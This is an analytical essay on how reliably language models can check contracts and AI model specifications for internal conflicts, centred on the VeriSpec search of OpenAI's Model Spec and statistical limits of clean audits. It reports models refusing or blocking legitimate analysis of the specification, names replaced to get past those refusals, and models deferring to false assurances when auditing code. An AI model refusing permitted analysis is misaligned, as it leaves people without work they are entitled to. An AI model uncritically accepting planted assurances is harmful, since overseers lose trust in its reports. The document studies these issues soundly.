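The Law Society, the professional association for solicitors in England and Wales, has published practical advice in an interview titled *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*. In it, Iain Murdoch, head of legal AI at the firm Mills & Reeve, warns about hallucinations, sales hype and the risk of putting client documents into public chatbots. He recommends other machine learning tools for strict data extraction because generative AI is built to produce new text. He does not mention any duty to verify a model's findings or explain how a solicitor should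 treat a report that a contract is consistent. The interview is only advice and does not change solicitors' ordinary duty to do competent work.

Once the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act apply, providers of these systems must enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the company supplying the system, while psychological research also traces the bias to the workplace that uses it. They add that the duty would be hard to enforce because proving that an overseer was biased often requires knowing the right decision, which for a contract could mean finding a conflict that everyone had missed.

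### The time that verification takes

*Caveat Lector* (2024) argued that having to verify every response largely defeats the purpose of using a language model. *From Process to Evidence* cites a later version of this argument, the "verification-value paradox", which holds that the more efficiently a tool produces legal work, the more its output needs checking by hand, and that this checking often leaves little net benefit.

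How strong this argument is depends on what the model reports. If a full review takes a lawyer time $T$, running the model and reading its answer takes $a$, and verifying the answer takes $v$, the time saved is

$$T - a - v$$

Suppose that $T$ is three hours, $a$ is ten minutes, and the model reports four conflicts that take five minutes each to check. Checking only those conflicts saves the lawyer two and a half hours, but does not show that there are no others. To verify that, the lawyer has to do the full review, so $v$ is at least $T$ and using the model adds at least ten minutes. The paradox therefore holds almost exactly for a clean verdict.

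Students in the Los Angeles trial finished faster with the recommendations, even though they had to check them. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistance works best where people can verify an answer more quickly than they could find it. The quoted passages made such quick verification possible for most requirements. However, the students accepted some wrong recommendations, so they did not verify everything.

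Defenders of machine review can reply that the full human review in this calculation seldom happens. *From Process to Evidence* calls for tests that compare a tool with what people do now. In Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests for default judgment and found that six had defects that should have been fatal. The court had not rejected any of them on the requirements in the audit. In the trial, students without the program rejected 8 of 11 claims with fatal defects, and students with it rejected 9. Both groups had a checklist and more time than court staff, so their results do not show how much the program would help in the court, but the court's checking plainly has room for improvement.

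According to The Law Society's interview, a firm working on a large transaction might once have read only 10% of the contracts to keep the cost down, but with AI it could review them all. In the invented set of 1,000 contracts, 100 contained a conflict. A lawyer who read 100 contracts at random would come across about 10 of these and, at the 44% recall of the human reviewers in the test by He and colleagues, would find four or five. Even a model with 5% recall would find as many if it read all 1,000. The model in the example found 70, along with 90 false conflicts, and checking those 160 reported conflicts would probably take less time than reading 100 contracts.

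This reply is strong when most of the contracts would otherwise go unread. But a lawyer who has read only a tenth of them knows that the rest are unread and can warn the client. After 840 clean verdicts, the lawyer may tell the client that those contracts are fine, even though 30 contain a conflict.

The reply is weaker for a single important contract that a lawyer would otherwise read in full. He and colleagues found that GPT-4o had 57% recall on errors for which people had 44%. If a lawyer and the model missed errors independently, together they would find 76%. On these figures, the model alone would find more errors than the lawyer alone, but its recall would be 19 percentage points lower than that of the two together. On this view, verification is worth the time because it adds a second review that finds different errors. The lawyer and the model probably miss some of the same difficult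 errors, which would make the gain smaller.

Newer models may outperform lawyers by more, at least on some tasks. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, still higher than any human group's. Predicting a missing term is a different skill from finding a contradiction. A model that relies on what contracts usually provide might overlook an unusual clause, though Arbel and Hoffman did not test this.

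Courts already accept incomplete machine review in one area, the search for relevant documents before trial. *From Process to Evidence* explains that this works because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the parties can use that sample to estimate the software's recall. Judges have accepted such estimates for more than a decade.

Estimating recall in the same way is much harder for conflicts because they are rare. If a contract with 1,770 pairs of provisions contains three conflicts, a random sample of 100 pairs has only a 16% chance of including even one. A lawyer who carefully checked those 100 pairs and found no conflicts would have learned very little about the other 1,670.

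## VeriSpec: a search for inconsistencies in OpenAI's Model Spec

Random checks seldom find a conflict, so an efficient search has to pick out the pairs of provisions that are likely to interact. Xie and colleagues built a program called VeriSpec to do this and ran it on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public model specification. They also gave the whole document to the same language model and asked it for inconsistencies, which is close to what a lawyer does with a contract.

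### How the Model Spec ranks its rules

Each section of the Model Spec has one of five authority levels. OpenAI (2025) defines them as follows in the version of October 2025.

| Level | Who can override its rules |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through its own messages to the model |
| Developer | Businesses that build products on the model, if they do so explicitly |
| User | Users or developers, if they do so explicitly |
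| Guideline | Users or developers, even by implication |

For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. The ranking settles conflicts between levels, as clause 12 does in the machine-parts contract.

Conflicts between sections at the same level are harder to resolve. Under the October 2025 version, the model should "default to inaction" when two root rules conflict, and context can override guidelines. There is no general rule for conflicts between two system-level sections or two user-level sections, so conflicts seem most likely there.

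Changing the ranking can also remove conflicts without changing the rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level had the same authority as the system level until September 2025, when OpenAI ranked it higher. Since then, the ranking has resolved any conflict between the two.

### Extracting, grouping and checking the rules

Xie and colleagues used the version of the Model Spec dated 18 August 2026. They first replaced names such as "OpenAI" and "GPT-4.1" with invented ones, because commercial models often refused to analyse the original in depth. OpenAI had already marked 279 principles with short codes, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, marked 126 more, for a total of 405. Claude Code then turned each principle into a rule that states its authority level, when it applies and what it requires. Each rule also came with context: the examples, definitions and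 exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its meaning.

The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs, most of them about unrelated matters. To avoid checking every pair, Xie and colleagues had Claude Code sort the rules into 45 topics, such as when to ask a clarifying question. A rule could belong to several topics, and 162 did. Rules with the same topic and authority level formed 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. The program merged small groups with related ones at the same level, leaving 32 units of 5 to 26 rules each.

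Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then checked each unit. It could report two rules as inconsistent only if it supplied three things:

- a concrete situation in which both rules apply
- an argument that no response could satisfy both
- an argument that the context does not resolve the clash

The program ran this check five times on each unit, for a total of 160 requests. Two reviewers then independently judged every reported pair and discussed the ones they disagreed on.

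### A conflict over broken code

One of the conflicts involves two user-level rules. When a user asks the model to transform a text, the model should not change anything the user did not ask it to change. The other rule says that code generated for functional use should "typically" run without syntax errors. Suppose a user pastes in this invented Python function, asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back:

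```
def area(width, height)
    return width * height
```

The first line lacks a colon at the end, so the function will not run. If the model only adds comments, it returns broken code, but if it also adds the colon, it changes something the user did not mention. It cannot explain the problem in a separate note, because the guidance on transformations rules out commentary when the user wants only the output. VeriSpec reported the pair because the document does not establish which rule prevails.

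The model might be able to avoid the conflict. The user asked for comments, so it could add one saying that the first line needs a colon. The user would then know about the error, and the original code would be unchanged. The code still would not run, but the rule is about what code should "typically" do. That wording allows exceptions, and the conflict disappears if a user's own faulty code is one of them.

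### Results, and what happens when a model just "checks the document"

Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. They ran each of the six methods five times with Claude Opus 5. The third column shows whether the model had to supply the situation and the two arguments.

| Method | What the model received | Arguments required | Reported | Validated | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
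| Agent | Whole document | No | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| Single prompt | Whole document | No | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Section text | One section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Section rules | Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Plain detection | VeriSpec's 32 units | No | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | VeriSpec's 32 units | Yes | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

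The first two methods are the closest to a plain request to "check this document". They reported only false conflicts and missed all five conflicts that VeriSpec found. A common mistake was to notice a tension between two passages and overlook a nearby exception. In one case, the model reported that a permission to transform text clashed with the bans on certain content, although the passage granting the permission says it still applies to such content.

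Neither method directly produced a false verdict of consistency. But someone who investigated all 16 reports from the single prompt and correctly rejected each one might reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that the document was consistent.

Part of the problem is how the rules are grouped. Both section-based methods required the arguments but found only one conflict, between two rules in the same section. They could not find the code conflict because its two rules are in different sections. Plain detection used VeriSpec's units and found real conflicts, but it also reported 218 false ones.

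Xie and colleagues did not test a prompt that both contained the whole document and required the arguments. A lawyer could easily add that requirement, but the experiment does not show how much it would help. Xie and colleagues also ran the single prompt only five times. For the price of VeriSpec's search, they could have run it more than 50 times, and some of those runs might have found a real conflict.

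Requiring arguments cut false reports from 218 to 8, a difference far too large to be chance. It may not have increased the number of real conflicts found, since the difference between plain detection's three and VeriSpec's five could easily be chance. The three are presumably among the five, because Xie and colleagues describe only five in total. If so, plain detection missed two real conflicts despite reporting 17 times as many candidates.

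The total cost of the search depends more on precision than on the price of running the model. Plain detection cost $15.82 per validated conflict and VeriSpec cost $11.12, excluding the reviewers' time. If each of the two reviewers spent ten minutes on every report, plain detection would require about 74 hours of review, or 25 hours per validated conflict. VeriSpec would require a little over four hours, or less than one hour per conflict.

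With only 13 reports, VeriSpec's precision on similar documents could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 68%. Xie and colleagues do not say who the reviewers were, how often they disagreed or whether they knew which method had produced each report. VeriSpec's reports also included a detailed argument that the conflict existed, which might have persuaded reviewers to accept some they would otherwise have rejected.

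### The pairs that VeriSpec did not compare

Xie and colleagues do not report recall, because nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in the Model Spec and they did not insert any known ones.

The maximum number of rule pairs the search could have covered can be calculated from VeriSpec's figures. A unit of 26 rules, the largest size, contains 325 pairs. Multiplying 325 by the number of units at each level gives the maximum number of pairs that could have shared a unit at that level.

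| Level | Rules | Pairs | Units | Most pairs that could share a unit | Validated conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 190 | 17,955 | 14 | 4,550 (25%) | 0 |
| System | 15 | 105 | 1 | 105 (100%) | 1 |
| Developer | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 (100%) | 0 |
| User | 87 | 3,741 | 8 | 2,600 (70%) | 4 |
| Guideline | 108 | 5,778 | 8 | 2,600 (45%) | 0 |
| Total | 405 | 27,589 | 32 | 9,865 (36%) | 5 |

The true coverage is lower, because the median unit has 16 rules. If half of the units contain at most 16 rules (120 pairs) and the other half at most 26, the units contain at most 7,120 pairs in total. At least 74% of same-level rule pairs therefore never appeared together in a unit. The model may also have skipped some pairs within a unit.

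Most of the omitted pairs are probably harmless, since a rule about tone and a rule about deleting files seldom apply to the same decision. Xie and colleagues found that rules that refer to each other shared a topic about seven times as often as random pairs, so the topics capture real connections. But conflicts can arise between rules in different topics. In the code example, the first rule belongs to a topic about transforming text and the second to one about output formats. They apparently ended up in the same unit only because the program had merged small groups.

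The table gives reason for caution about the absence of root-level conflicts. VeriSpec reported candidates at the root and guideline levels, but the reviewers rejected them all, possibly because the document resolves such clashes through inaction or context. However, the search also left out the largest share of pairs at these levels.

VeriSpec also excludes the 54,221 pairs of rules from different levels, because the ranking settles any conflict between them. A drafter might still want to know about these conflicts. If a root rule overrides a user-level rule whenever the user-level rule applies, the user-level rule has no effect, which OpenAI may not have intended.

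Some conflicts involve more than two rules. Suppose a contract requires delivery in the first week of the month, on a Monday and never on a public holiday. The supplier can always satisfy any two of these requirements, but not all three when the first Monday is a holiday. VeriSpec's definition compares two rules at a time, so it could catch this conflict only by treating one requirement as context for the other two.

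### Whether a sixth run would have found more

According to Xie and colleagues, the number of different candidates levels off at the fifth run, "where all candidates have been found". But there were only five runs, and a running total always reaches its final value by the last one, so this cannot show that a sixth run would have found no new candidates.

Across five runs, VeriSpec made 17 reports, which Xie and colleagues reduced to 13 candidates by merging duplicates. At most four candidates can have appeared more than once, so at least nine appeared only once. If the model reliably found every conflict it could find, most candidates would have appeared in all five runs.

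A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good roughly estimates the probability that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that have occurred only once. At least 9 of VeriSpec's 17 reports occurred only once, which gives a probability of at least 53%. Since VeriSpec made an average of 3.4 reports per run, a sixth run would be expected to add about two new candidates. At a precision of 38.5%, there would be a fair chance that one of them was a real conflict. The estimate is imprecise with so few reports, but it suggests that the search was incomplete.

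### Are the five conflicts real?

Besides the code conflict, the reviewers validated four others.

| Level | First rule | Second rule | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Obey applicable law, including local law | Tell the user about anything omitted for legal reasons | A law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it |
| User | In answering questions about grave human rights violations, say clearly that they are wrong | In creative work, do not impose an objective point of view | A user wants a fictional monologue in favour of legal slavery |
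| User | When a program will process the output, transform the text without comment | Point out false premises in a request | A developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" |
| User | The model may be polite to avoid worsening concerns about self-image | Do not flatter the user | A user who has put their child at risk writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom" |

The legal conflict seems the strongest, because both rules are firm and such a law makes it impossible to follow both. However, the overview of the October 2025 version contains a possible exception. It says that in products such as ChatGPT, localisation should never override principles above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". If the August 2026 version kept this wording, the law arguably prevails. But OpenAI wrote the overview mainly for human readers, so it may not count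 as an instruction to the model.

The slavery monologue is a more doubtful example of a conflict. The first rule covers *questions* about human rights violations, and a request for fiction is not obviously a question, so the rule may not apply.

In the translation case, the false sentence is the text to be translated. The request does not assume that the sentence is true, so it may not be a premise. According to OpenAI's release notes, the August 2026 update clarified how the model should handle false premises, so the second rule may have been new or recently reworded when VeriSpec examined it.

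In the last conflict, the first rule says that the model "may" be polite, so a model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. The two rules conflict only if being unable to use a permission counts as failing to follow it. Even then, it is unclear whether a rule about self-image covers doubts about being a good parent.

The user-level conflicts are also open to a general objection. In the October 2025 version, user-level rules are defaults that a user or developer can override with an explicit instruction. The developer who wants only the translation has arguably overridden the rule about false premises, and the parent who asks for reassurance has arguably overridden the rule against flattery. One could reply that neither mentioned the rule. The original objection hardly affects the code conflict, because a user who asks for comments has given no instruction about the missing colon.

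The legal and code conflicts therefore seem defensible, while the other three depend on debatable readings. If only those two are real, VeriSpec's precision falls to 15%, while the section-based methods stay at 10% and 12.5%, because each found only the legal conflict. VeriSpec's clear lead over them depends largely on how the reviewers judged the three disputed cases. The whole-document requests found none of the five conflicts, so they fail however those three are judged.

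### OpenAI's response

Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts to OpenAI. They write that the Model Spec's developers "responded positively and have initiated internal discussions", but they don't say whether the developers agreed that every case was a conflict.

OpenAI published a substantial revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, ten weeks after the version that VeriSpec examined. According to a copy of the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision reorganises the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, changes some defaults, and drops most of the detailed style guidance. The announcement does not mention VeriSpec or any contradictions, so it gives no reason to think that the five conflicts prompted the revision. The revision may still have resolved some of them by removing or rewording the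 rules involved. It may also have introduced new conflicts, which would take another search to find.

### Disagreement between models as a sign of faulty rules

VeriSpec examines the text of the rules. Two other groups looked for faults indirectly, by observing how different models apply the same rules.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user wants an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). For a request $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement is

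$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

Here $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, and STD is the standard deviation. If five models score 6, 6, 3, 0 and 0 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.7, which is above the threshold of 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues set for high disagreement.

Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. An answer failed if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

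| 1,000 requests chosen from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the twelve models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers to a request and none complies with the Model Spec, its rules may conflict so that no answer could comply. It may also be, for example, that all five models behaved badly or that the judges were mistaken. The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 out of a possible 1. Of the requests where the models' answers differed most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure. The models and judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might give different figures.

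Some of the problems Zhang and colleagues describe as contradictions are closer to vagueness. They point to a tension between assuming that users have good intentions and refusing risky requests. In the October 2025 version, which is later than the one they tested, the assumption applies outside the specific restrictions, so the restrictions prevail. The difficulty is deciding whether a request falls under a restriction. A drafter would want to fix that too, but the model can still follow both rules.

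The method can also miss real problems. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all of OpenAI's models refused. Zhang and colleagues considered this a breach of the rule that the model should present views across the spectrum of opinion. A search for high disagreement would have missed the case because the models all made the same choice. Xie and colleagues make the same criticism and add that models may disagree because their developers trained them differently, even if the rules are sound.

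In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used disagreement between models to improve rules they were writing at Cisco for labeling conversations as harassment, hate speech or nonviolent crime. When two models read the same definition and label a conversation differently, a program traces the disagreement to a passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The resulting rules for harassment are more than 300 lines long.

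Models given one-paragraph definitions disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the detailed rules, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The largest reduction was 57-fold. The smaller GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the larger models, presumably because it could not follow the detailed rules, so a tester who relied on it would mistake its errors for flaws in the rules.

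Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Berlin and Swanda insist on using models from different companies, because models from one family share biases and may misread a rule in the same way. But even unrelated models can agree on how to handle a real conflict. If clause 12 were missing from the machine-parts contract, every model might advise paying on the earlier date because it seems safer, even though the contract would still contain the conflict.

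VeriSpec's five runs all used the same model, so they could all have missed the same conflicts. Xie and colleagues also tried two other models. Claude Fable 5.1 blocked most of the requests because of Anthropic's restrictions on cybersecurity content. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced "similar findings" at a higher cost, but Xie and colleagues do not say how many of the 13 candidates it reported or whether it found any new ones. The overlap matters because if each model found real conflicts that the other missed, there are probably more that both missed.

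## What a clean audit of a specification would establish

Reviewers accepted five of VeriSpec's reports on the Model Spec, so that search was not clean. If a similar search of another specification found nothing, the chance that the document contains no conflicts would depend on how many conflicts such documents usually contain and on the search's recall. Nobody has measured either for the Model Spec.

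### How many conflicts may remain

The formula $(1-r)^k$, applied earlier to ContractScrub, gives the chance that a reviewer misses every error in a document with $k$ errors. An auditor does not know $k$. The Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives the probability that a document contains $n$ conflicts when similar documents contain $m$ on average:

$$P(N=n) = \frac{e^{-m}\,m^n}{n!}$$

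Suppose the search finds each conflict with probability $r$, independently of the others. The probability that a document contains $n$ conflicts and the search misses them all is

$$\frac{e^{-m}\,m^n}{n!}\,(1-r)^n = \frac{e^{-m}\,[m(1-r)]^n}{n!}$$

Adding this up over every possible $n$ gives the probability of a clean result, $e^{-mr}$. Dividing by that probability gives the distribution of the conflicts that remain after a clean audit:

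$$P(N=n \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{e^{-m(1-r)}\,[m(1-r)]^n}{n!}$$

This is another Poisson distribution, with mean $m(1-r)$, so the chance that no conflict remains is $e^{-m(1-r)}$. For documents that contain five conflicts on average, the results are:

| Recall of the search | Average number remaining | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 5 | 0.7% |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2 | 13.5% |
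| 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

GPT-5.4's estimated recall on ContractScrub is close to 60%. After a clean audit with 60% recall, a document is 20 times as likely to be free of conflicts as it was before, but there is still an 86% chance that it contains at least one.

The calculation still holds when some conflicts are harder to find than others, provided that $r$ is the average over the conflicts that real documents contain. If the search finds 95% of the easy conflicts and 25% of the hard ones, and both kinds are equally common, an average of two conflicts still remain, and most of those are hard ones. The calculation also assumes that the people who check the model's reports never reject a real conflict.

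If $m$ is known, the number of conflicts found is independent of the number missed. With $m = 5$ and 60% recall, an average of two remain whether the audit found none or four. In practice $m$ is uncertain, and a clean result is evidence that it is low. Suppose half of all specifications come from careful drafters and contain one conflict on average, while the other half average nine. The overall average is still five, but after a clean audit with 60% recall, the specification has a 99% chance of coming from a careful drafter and a 67% chance of containing no conflicts. The auditor can claim the 67% figure only with good reason to believe that specifications vary this much.

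Uncertainty about recall has the opposite effect. Suppose $m$ is known to be five, but the recall is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. The average is again 60%, yet the chance that no conflict remains is only 6%, compared with 13.5% when the recall is known to be 60%. A search with 30% recall is much more likely to find nothing than one with 90% recall, so a clean result suggests that the recall was low. The auditor has to measure the recall to rule this out.

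### Measuring recall with planted conflicts

A tester can plant conflicts in copies of the specification and count how many the search finds. If it finds all $n$ of them, the highest miss rate $q$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies the equation behind the earlier example of a lawyer's ten test contracts:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

The last column below uses this miss rate for a specification from a group that averages five conflicts.

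| Planted conflicts, all found | Miss rate could be as high as | Chance that none remain at that miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 11% |
| 10 | 26% | 27% |
| 20 | 14% | 50% |
| 60 | 5% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

A search that finds all five planted conflicts could still miss nearly half of conflicts in general. One that finds 57 out of 60 could miss up to 12%. Planting 60 conflicts in a single copy would make it very unlike the original, so a tester might plant three in each of 20 copies.

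The tester also has to plant conflicts wherever real ones could occur, including between rules that the search never compares. In VeriSpec's search of the Model Spec, at least 74% of the same-level pairs never shared a unit. Suppose a search finds 95% of the conflicts between rules it compares, but only half of the real conflicts are between such rules. Its recall is then 47.5%, and the chance that no conflicts remain after a clean audit is 7%. A tester who planted conflicts only inside the units would measure 95% recall and calculate that chance as 78%.

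Even well-placed planted conflicts may be easier to find than natural ones. Testers have to be sure that each planted conflict is a real one, so they tend to choose blatant cases. Drafters have usually reviewed a specification several times before an audit, so they have probably already removed the blatant natural conflicts. An inserted sentence may also differ in style from the surrounding text, and a model might respond to that difference rather than to the conflict. Testers can also plant only the kinds of conflict they can think of.

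Developers could partly check for this by running the search on old versions of a specification that contained conflicts they have since repaired. Those conflicts arose naturally, but someone found them, so they may still be easier to detect than the ones nobody has found.

### Repeating the search

Xie and colleagues ran VeriSpec's check five times on each unit to reduce the number of missed conflicts. How much this helps depends on why a single run misses them. The table compares three possible explanations for a recall of 60% in one run, again with an average of five conflicts.

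| Why one run misses 40% | Recall of five runs | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone, afresh in every run | 99% | 95% |
| The model never notices 30% of conflicts, and misses some of the others by chance | 70% | 22% |
| The model never notices 40% of conflicts | 60% | 13.5% |

Some of VeriSpec's misses were probably due to chance, since most of its candidates appeared in only one of the five runs. But all five runs used the same extracted rules in the same 32 units. If the extraction step had misstated a rule, or if two conflicting rules were in different units, the error would have affected every run. A tester can allow for such shared errors by measuring the recall of the whole procedure, counting a planted conflict as found if any of the five runs reports it. Measuring one run and assuming the others are independent would give 99% in all three rows.

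A clean result is the weakest evidence of consistency when it follows a repair based on the same search. If a search with 60% recall finds five conflicts, the document probably contained about eight. After the drafters fix those five, about three remain, and the search has already missed all of them once. If the model cannot recognise them, or never compares the rules involved, every later run will also be clean.

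### Showing a second model the first one's report

A different model is less likely to have the same blind spots, as long as it works from the document alone, but a drafter may be tempted to give it the first model's clean report and ask whether the report is right. If two models each find 60% of conflicts independently, together they find 84%, and the chance that none remain rises from 13.5% to 45%.

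Liu and Gao tested how models that audit computer code respond to false assurances, and also measured the effect on the models' verdicts. They used pairs of functions (short sections of a program), one with a known security hole and one with the hole repaired. They compared the verdicts a model gave when it saw true notes about the safety checks on certain operations with those it gave when it saw false notes about the same operations.

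With true notes, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of the holes. When the notes falsely stated that the missing safety check was present, it found 64%. In a follow-up, false assurances significantly reduced the share of holes found by four of seven models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms, which wrongly claimed that a check was missing, did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations and sometimes improved it. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes and 79% with false alarms. It tended to look for the check and find it when told it was missing, but often repeated the claim and moved on when told it was present.

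Two of the first four configurations showed almost no effect, although one of them, qwen-plus, lost 11 points on a later set of functions. The assurances were also about particular lines of code, whereas a clean report covers a whole document. Liu and Gao describe an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues that comes closer to a clean report. Shahriar and colleagues told models, among other cues, that an earlier automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", and all eight were susceptible to cues of this kind.

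If similar deference occurs with specifications, a second model would help less. If the first report lowered the second model's recall on the remaining conflicts by 19 points, from 60% to 41%, the combined recall would fall from 84% to 76%, and the chance that no conflicts remain would fall from 45% to 31%.

Warning the model does not reliably prevent this. Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim to verify. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose among several wordings, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be due to chance. Drafters who try ten prompts on the same planted conflicts and report the best one's recall would be misled in the same way, so they need new conflicts for the final measurement.

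A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then received a list of the claims the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% on fresh functions. The smaller gain for qwen-plus could be due to chance. But this step can't be applied to a verdict of "no conflicts found", which contains no individual claims to check. The simplest precaution there is to withhold the first report until the second model has finished its own list of conflicts.

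### What a perfect search would leave open

Even if a search found every conflict that VeriSpec looks for, a clean result would apply only to pairs of rules at the same authority level. It would not cover conflicts among three or more rules, such as the three delivery terms that clash only when the first Monday of the month is a holiday. The 87 user-level rules in the Model Spec form 3,741 pairs but 105,995 groups of three, so checking every group of three would take far more work.

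VeriSpec also reports a pair of rules only if the model can describe a situation in which both apply. The model may fail to think of one even if it exists. For rules written in formal logic, software can sometimes prove that no such situation exists. Xie and colleagues decided against translating the specification into logic because doing so tends to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must", as well as defaults and exceptions. A proof would apply only to the translated rules, so conflicts could remain in the English text.

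A specification can be consistent and still lack rules it should contain. OpenAI could remove the conflict over broken code by deleting the rule that generated code should run, but the specification would then permit a model to write code that does not work. If a developer makes a clean audit the goal, drafters can achieve it by deleting rules or adding words like "typically". An auditor comparing two versions should therefore also check which requirements have disappeared.

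Some clean results depend on how the reviewers read the rules. Of VeriSpec's 13 candidates, the reviewers rejected eight, and three of the five they accepted are open to dispute. Stricter reviewers might have rejected those three, and might have declared another specification clean after rejecting every candidate. Publishing the rejected candidates, with the reason for each rejection, would let readers judge the decisions. Deciding what counts as a rule also involves judgement. Xie and colleagues counted "the assistant may refuse" as a rule, because it gives permission, but treated the document's example conversations only as context, so their definition does not count it as a conflict when an example shows a model breaking a rule.

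Finally, a model may fail to follow even a consistent specification. Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI has said its models' behaviour may diverge from the Model Spec, and that outsiders do not know which version the company used to train a given model. They describe separate tests for this, such as SpecEval by Ahmed and colleagues, which turns a specification's statements into prompts and has other models judge whether the answers comply. A clean audit can help interpret such tests, because if a model breaks a rule in a consistent specification, the developer cannot blame a conflicting rule.

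### Sampling what a search left behind

Courts already accept estimates from samples when lawyers search for relevant documents to hand over before a trial. Lawyers can estimate what they missed with an elusion test, in which they review a random sample of the documents that the search did not pick out or that reviewers judged irrelevant. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

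Philip Favro, a court-appointed special master, explained the method while settling a dispute in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023). Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro applied this rate to the full set, which had grown to about 660,000, and estimated that around 530 relevant documents remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly have been from about 70 to 2,000.

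After the sampling but before Favro's estimate, O2COOL proposed a new search term that turned up 28 documents, all of them relevant and none in the sample. These documents are weak evidence against the test, although Favro thought they cast doubt on it. Even a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The two relevant documents in the sample already suggested that hundreds remained in the discarded set, so Favro's decision to order another search did not depend on the test being faulty.

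His other, stronger criticism is that Deal Genius had collected many emails outside the scope of the case. Every irrelevant email lowers the elusion rate without changing the number of relevant documents missed. The rate alone also cannot give the recall, which depends on how many relevant documents the search found. If 530 were missed, recall would be about 9% based on the 54 documents that Deal Genius had produced just before the test, but about 80% based on the more than 2,000 it produced over the whole dispute. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed, because an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall.

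An elusion test would work poorly for a specification because conflicts are rare. VeriSpec's five validated conflicts are 0.02% of the Model Spec's 27,589 same-level pairs. Favro gives 2% as an example of a rate below which parties might stop searching, so nearly any specification would pass. At five minutes per pair, people would need 200 hours to check a sample of 2,397, and even if they found no conflicts, up to about 33 could plausibly remain.

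Auditors of specifications could still copy how these tests are reported. Deal Genius had to disclose the size of the discarded set, the size of the sample and the number of relevant documents in the sample, so O2COOL and Favro could recalculate the result and challenge it. The advice to sample reviewed documents also applies to specifications, because a second reviewer is much more likely to find a real conflict by rereading the candidates that the first reviewers rejected than by reading random pairs.

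### Limited assurance

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, distinguishes two kinds of conclusion an accountant can give. After the more thorough work needed for reasonable assurance, the accountant states positively that the information meets the relevant criteria. For limited assurance, the accountant states only that, based on the work done, nothing "has come to the attention of the practitioner" to suggest that the information is materially wrong. "The specification is internally consistent" is a positive conclusion, while "we found no conflicts" is closer to the limited kind.

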